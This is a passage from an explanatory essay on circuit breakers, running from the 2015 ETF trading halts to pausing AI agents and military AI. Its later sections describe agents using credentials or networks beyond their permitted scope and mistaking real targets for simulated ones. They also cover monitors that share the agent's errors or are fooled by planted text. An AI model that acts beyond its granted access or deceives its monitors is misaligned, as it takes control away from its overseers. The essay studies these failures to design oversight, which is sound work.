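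The halts stopped trading, but attempts to restart it often failed. The Investment Company Institute, which represents fund companies, wrote in *Traders, Start Your Engines* that exchanges had different rules for reopening, and that some halts came within a minute of the previous one ending. One large exchange let a fund reopen only near its last price. If the fund's value had moved further than that, the fund reopened at the wrong price, hit the limit of its allowed price range and was halted again.

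Three funds that track the S&P 500 suggest how much harm a bad restart could do. In two of them, the gap between buying and selling prices widened to about six times its normal size. In the third, which halted twice, it reached more than 250 times normal between the halts (SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of Trading and Market Quality Metrics on August 24, 2015*, 2017). The halts may not have caused all of this. Gerig and Murphy, in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, found that funds halted after trading surged and too few traders were willing to take the other side, which would have widened the gap anyway. But Eric Noll, the head of a brokerage, told an SEC committee that professional traders often stayed out of the reopening auctions, which kept the cycle of halts going (SIFMA's *SEC Investor Advisory Committee meeting*).

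A separate safeguard halts the whole market when the S&P 500 index falls 7 per cent. It perhaps should have done so here, but never did. *Equity Market Volatility*, from Hedge Fund Alpha, records that the largest fund that follows the index was down 7.8 per cent by 9:35. But many shares had not yet started trading on the New York Stock Exchange, and the index still used Friday's closing prices for them, so it never showed a fall of more than 5.2 per cent.

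In January 2017, the SEC approved a remedy for the restarts. According to *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Twelfth Amendment* (Federal Register, 2017), a halt now normally lasts until the listing exchange has reopened trading in the share, and no other exchange may resume trading without new price bands.

### Similar limits for agents and weapons

Designers of computer networks have tried similar limits. In 2002 Matthew Williamson of Hewlett-Packard proposed a throttle that lets a computer contact only about one unfamiliar machine a second and queues further requests. People doing ordinary work would hardly notice the delay, but a spreading virus would soon fill the queue, and the backlog would be a warning of infection.

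An AI agent's software could work in much the same way. If the agent tried to use a password nobody had given it, or to reach a network outside its permitted scope, the software would hold the request for 15 seconds while a program compared it with the agent's instructions. If the program found no permission there, it would halt the agent until a person released it. A five-minute halt would prevent only 60 actions by the agent at the port, and would probably end before anyone understood the problem. An open-ended halt would do the contractor little harm beyond delaying its shipping schedules.

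The owner must also specify exactly what the release does. The Patriot launchers on standby were in effect paused, and the F/A-18's pilot died because an order to ready them also ended the pause.

Militaries would need a more complicated arrangement. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law proposes a treaty that would build a circuit breaker into every AI weapon and every AI system that advises commanders. A score based on the number of combatants, fronts and types of weapon would track how fast a conflict was growing. If the score rose too quickly, all the systems would suspend or reduce their attacks but continue surveillance. The Center compares the treaty with the international agreement on chemical weapons, which has its own inspection body.

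That score would miss the flash war between North and South, which involved no soldiers and could have lasted seconds. A useful score for networks would have to count something else, such as hostile probes across a border each minute. Both governments would also have to accept the same count, and even that might not be enough. The stock market's safeguard failed in 2015 even though everyone agreed which index to use.

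Scharre also recommends circuit breakers in the interview with Rodriguez. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* proposes a more modest measure, an Autonomous Incidents Agreement modelled on the 1972 US-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea. Governments would use it to share information about military systems that use machine learning. It would not halt anything, but it could help an officer recognise another country's machine during a pause.

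### Could an enemy trigger the pause?

The main objection is that an attacker who knew the limit could exceed it on purpose to trigger a pause, then strike while the defender's systems were idle. Triggering a five-minute pause every ten minutes would keep them idle half the time. The attacker could also stay just below the limit and never trigger a pause.

One reply is to pause attack but not defence. This is easiest in computer networks, where the rule can depend on who owns the network. During a pause, a program could still block traffic, disconnect machines and restore files on its owner's network, but could not touch anybody else's. Under this rule, North's software could have closed its links but not probed South's networks, so South would have seen only the radars, which are weaker evidence of an attack. The distinction helps less with missiles. The Patriot is a defensive weapon, and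 the crew that shot down the Tornado thought they were defending themselves.

Another reply is that the pause should bind both sides, so that whoever triggers it has to stop too. But an aggressor could seize what it wanted first and then trigger the pause to keep it, or keep some systems without a breaker in reserve. Inspectors who can check a chemical plant cannot find every copy of a program, so they could miss these systems. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law accepts that defenders might suffer short-term defeats and considers this better than a wider war. A government about to lose territory would probably disagree and switch the breaker off.

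The objection is much weaker when an owner pauses its own agents in peacetime. If nobody ordered an attack, the owner loses almost nothing by stopping it and needs no treaty to do so. An enemy could still waste the owner's time with false triggers, but the defences would keep running.

### Can AI monitors close the gap?

AI can read far more alerts than people can. In Prophet's survey, 72 per cent of the security teams that already used AI said it had cut the time to investigate an alert by at least a quarter (Kohgadai, 2026, *State of AI in the SOC 2026*). If an investigation takes 40 minutes, cutting it by a quarter still leaves 30 minutes, in which an agent that acts every five seconds can take 360 actions. Results also vary widely, and 46 per cent of the teams that built their own AI tools had scrapped or replaced them.

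A monitor that can block an action saves much more time than one that writes a report for a person. In Anthropic's tests, blocking monitors were also more reliable than a monitor that read Mythos 5's reasoning afterwards and would have reached the same mistaken conclusion about the targets.

Shared mistakes of this kind can remove much of the benefit of a second system. Suppose that an agent mistakes a real target for a simulated one in 100 of 10,000 runs, and that a monitor with separate causes of error misses 5 per cent of those, so five attacks get through. If the monitor came from the same model and made the same mistake in half of the cases, it would miss those 50 and 5 per cent of the rest, so about 53 would get through. A different company's model might share fewer mistakes, but many models learn from similar text. It would help more to give the monitor different evidence, such as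 the network gateway's own list of connections, which does not depend on how the agent classifies the target.

An attacker can also try to deceive the monitor by planting text that describes a break-in as an authorised test. People may also trust the monitor too much, which is known as automation bias. If the monitor marks an alert as harmless, an overworked analyst has little reason to open the alert and may miss an attack. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites research suggesting that people may do worse with an automated aid than without one if the aid is right less than about 70 to 75 per cent of the time.

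A monitor's mistakes matter less if it can halt an agent but cannot release it or strike back. A false alarm then means some lost work. The person who releases the agent should check evidence that the monitor did not use, and should not have to decide within a minute.
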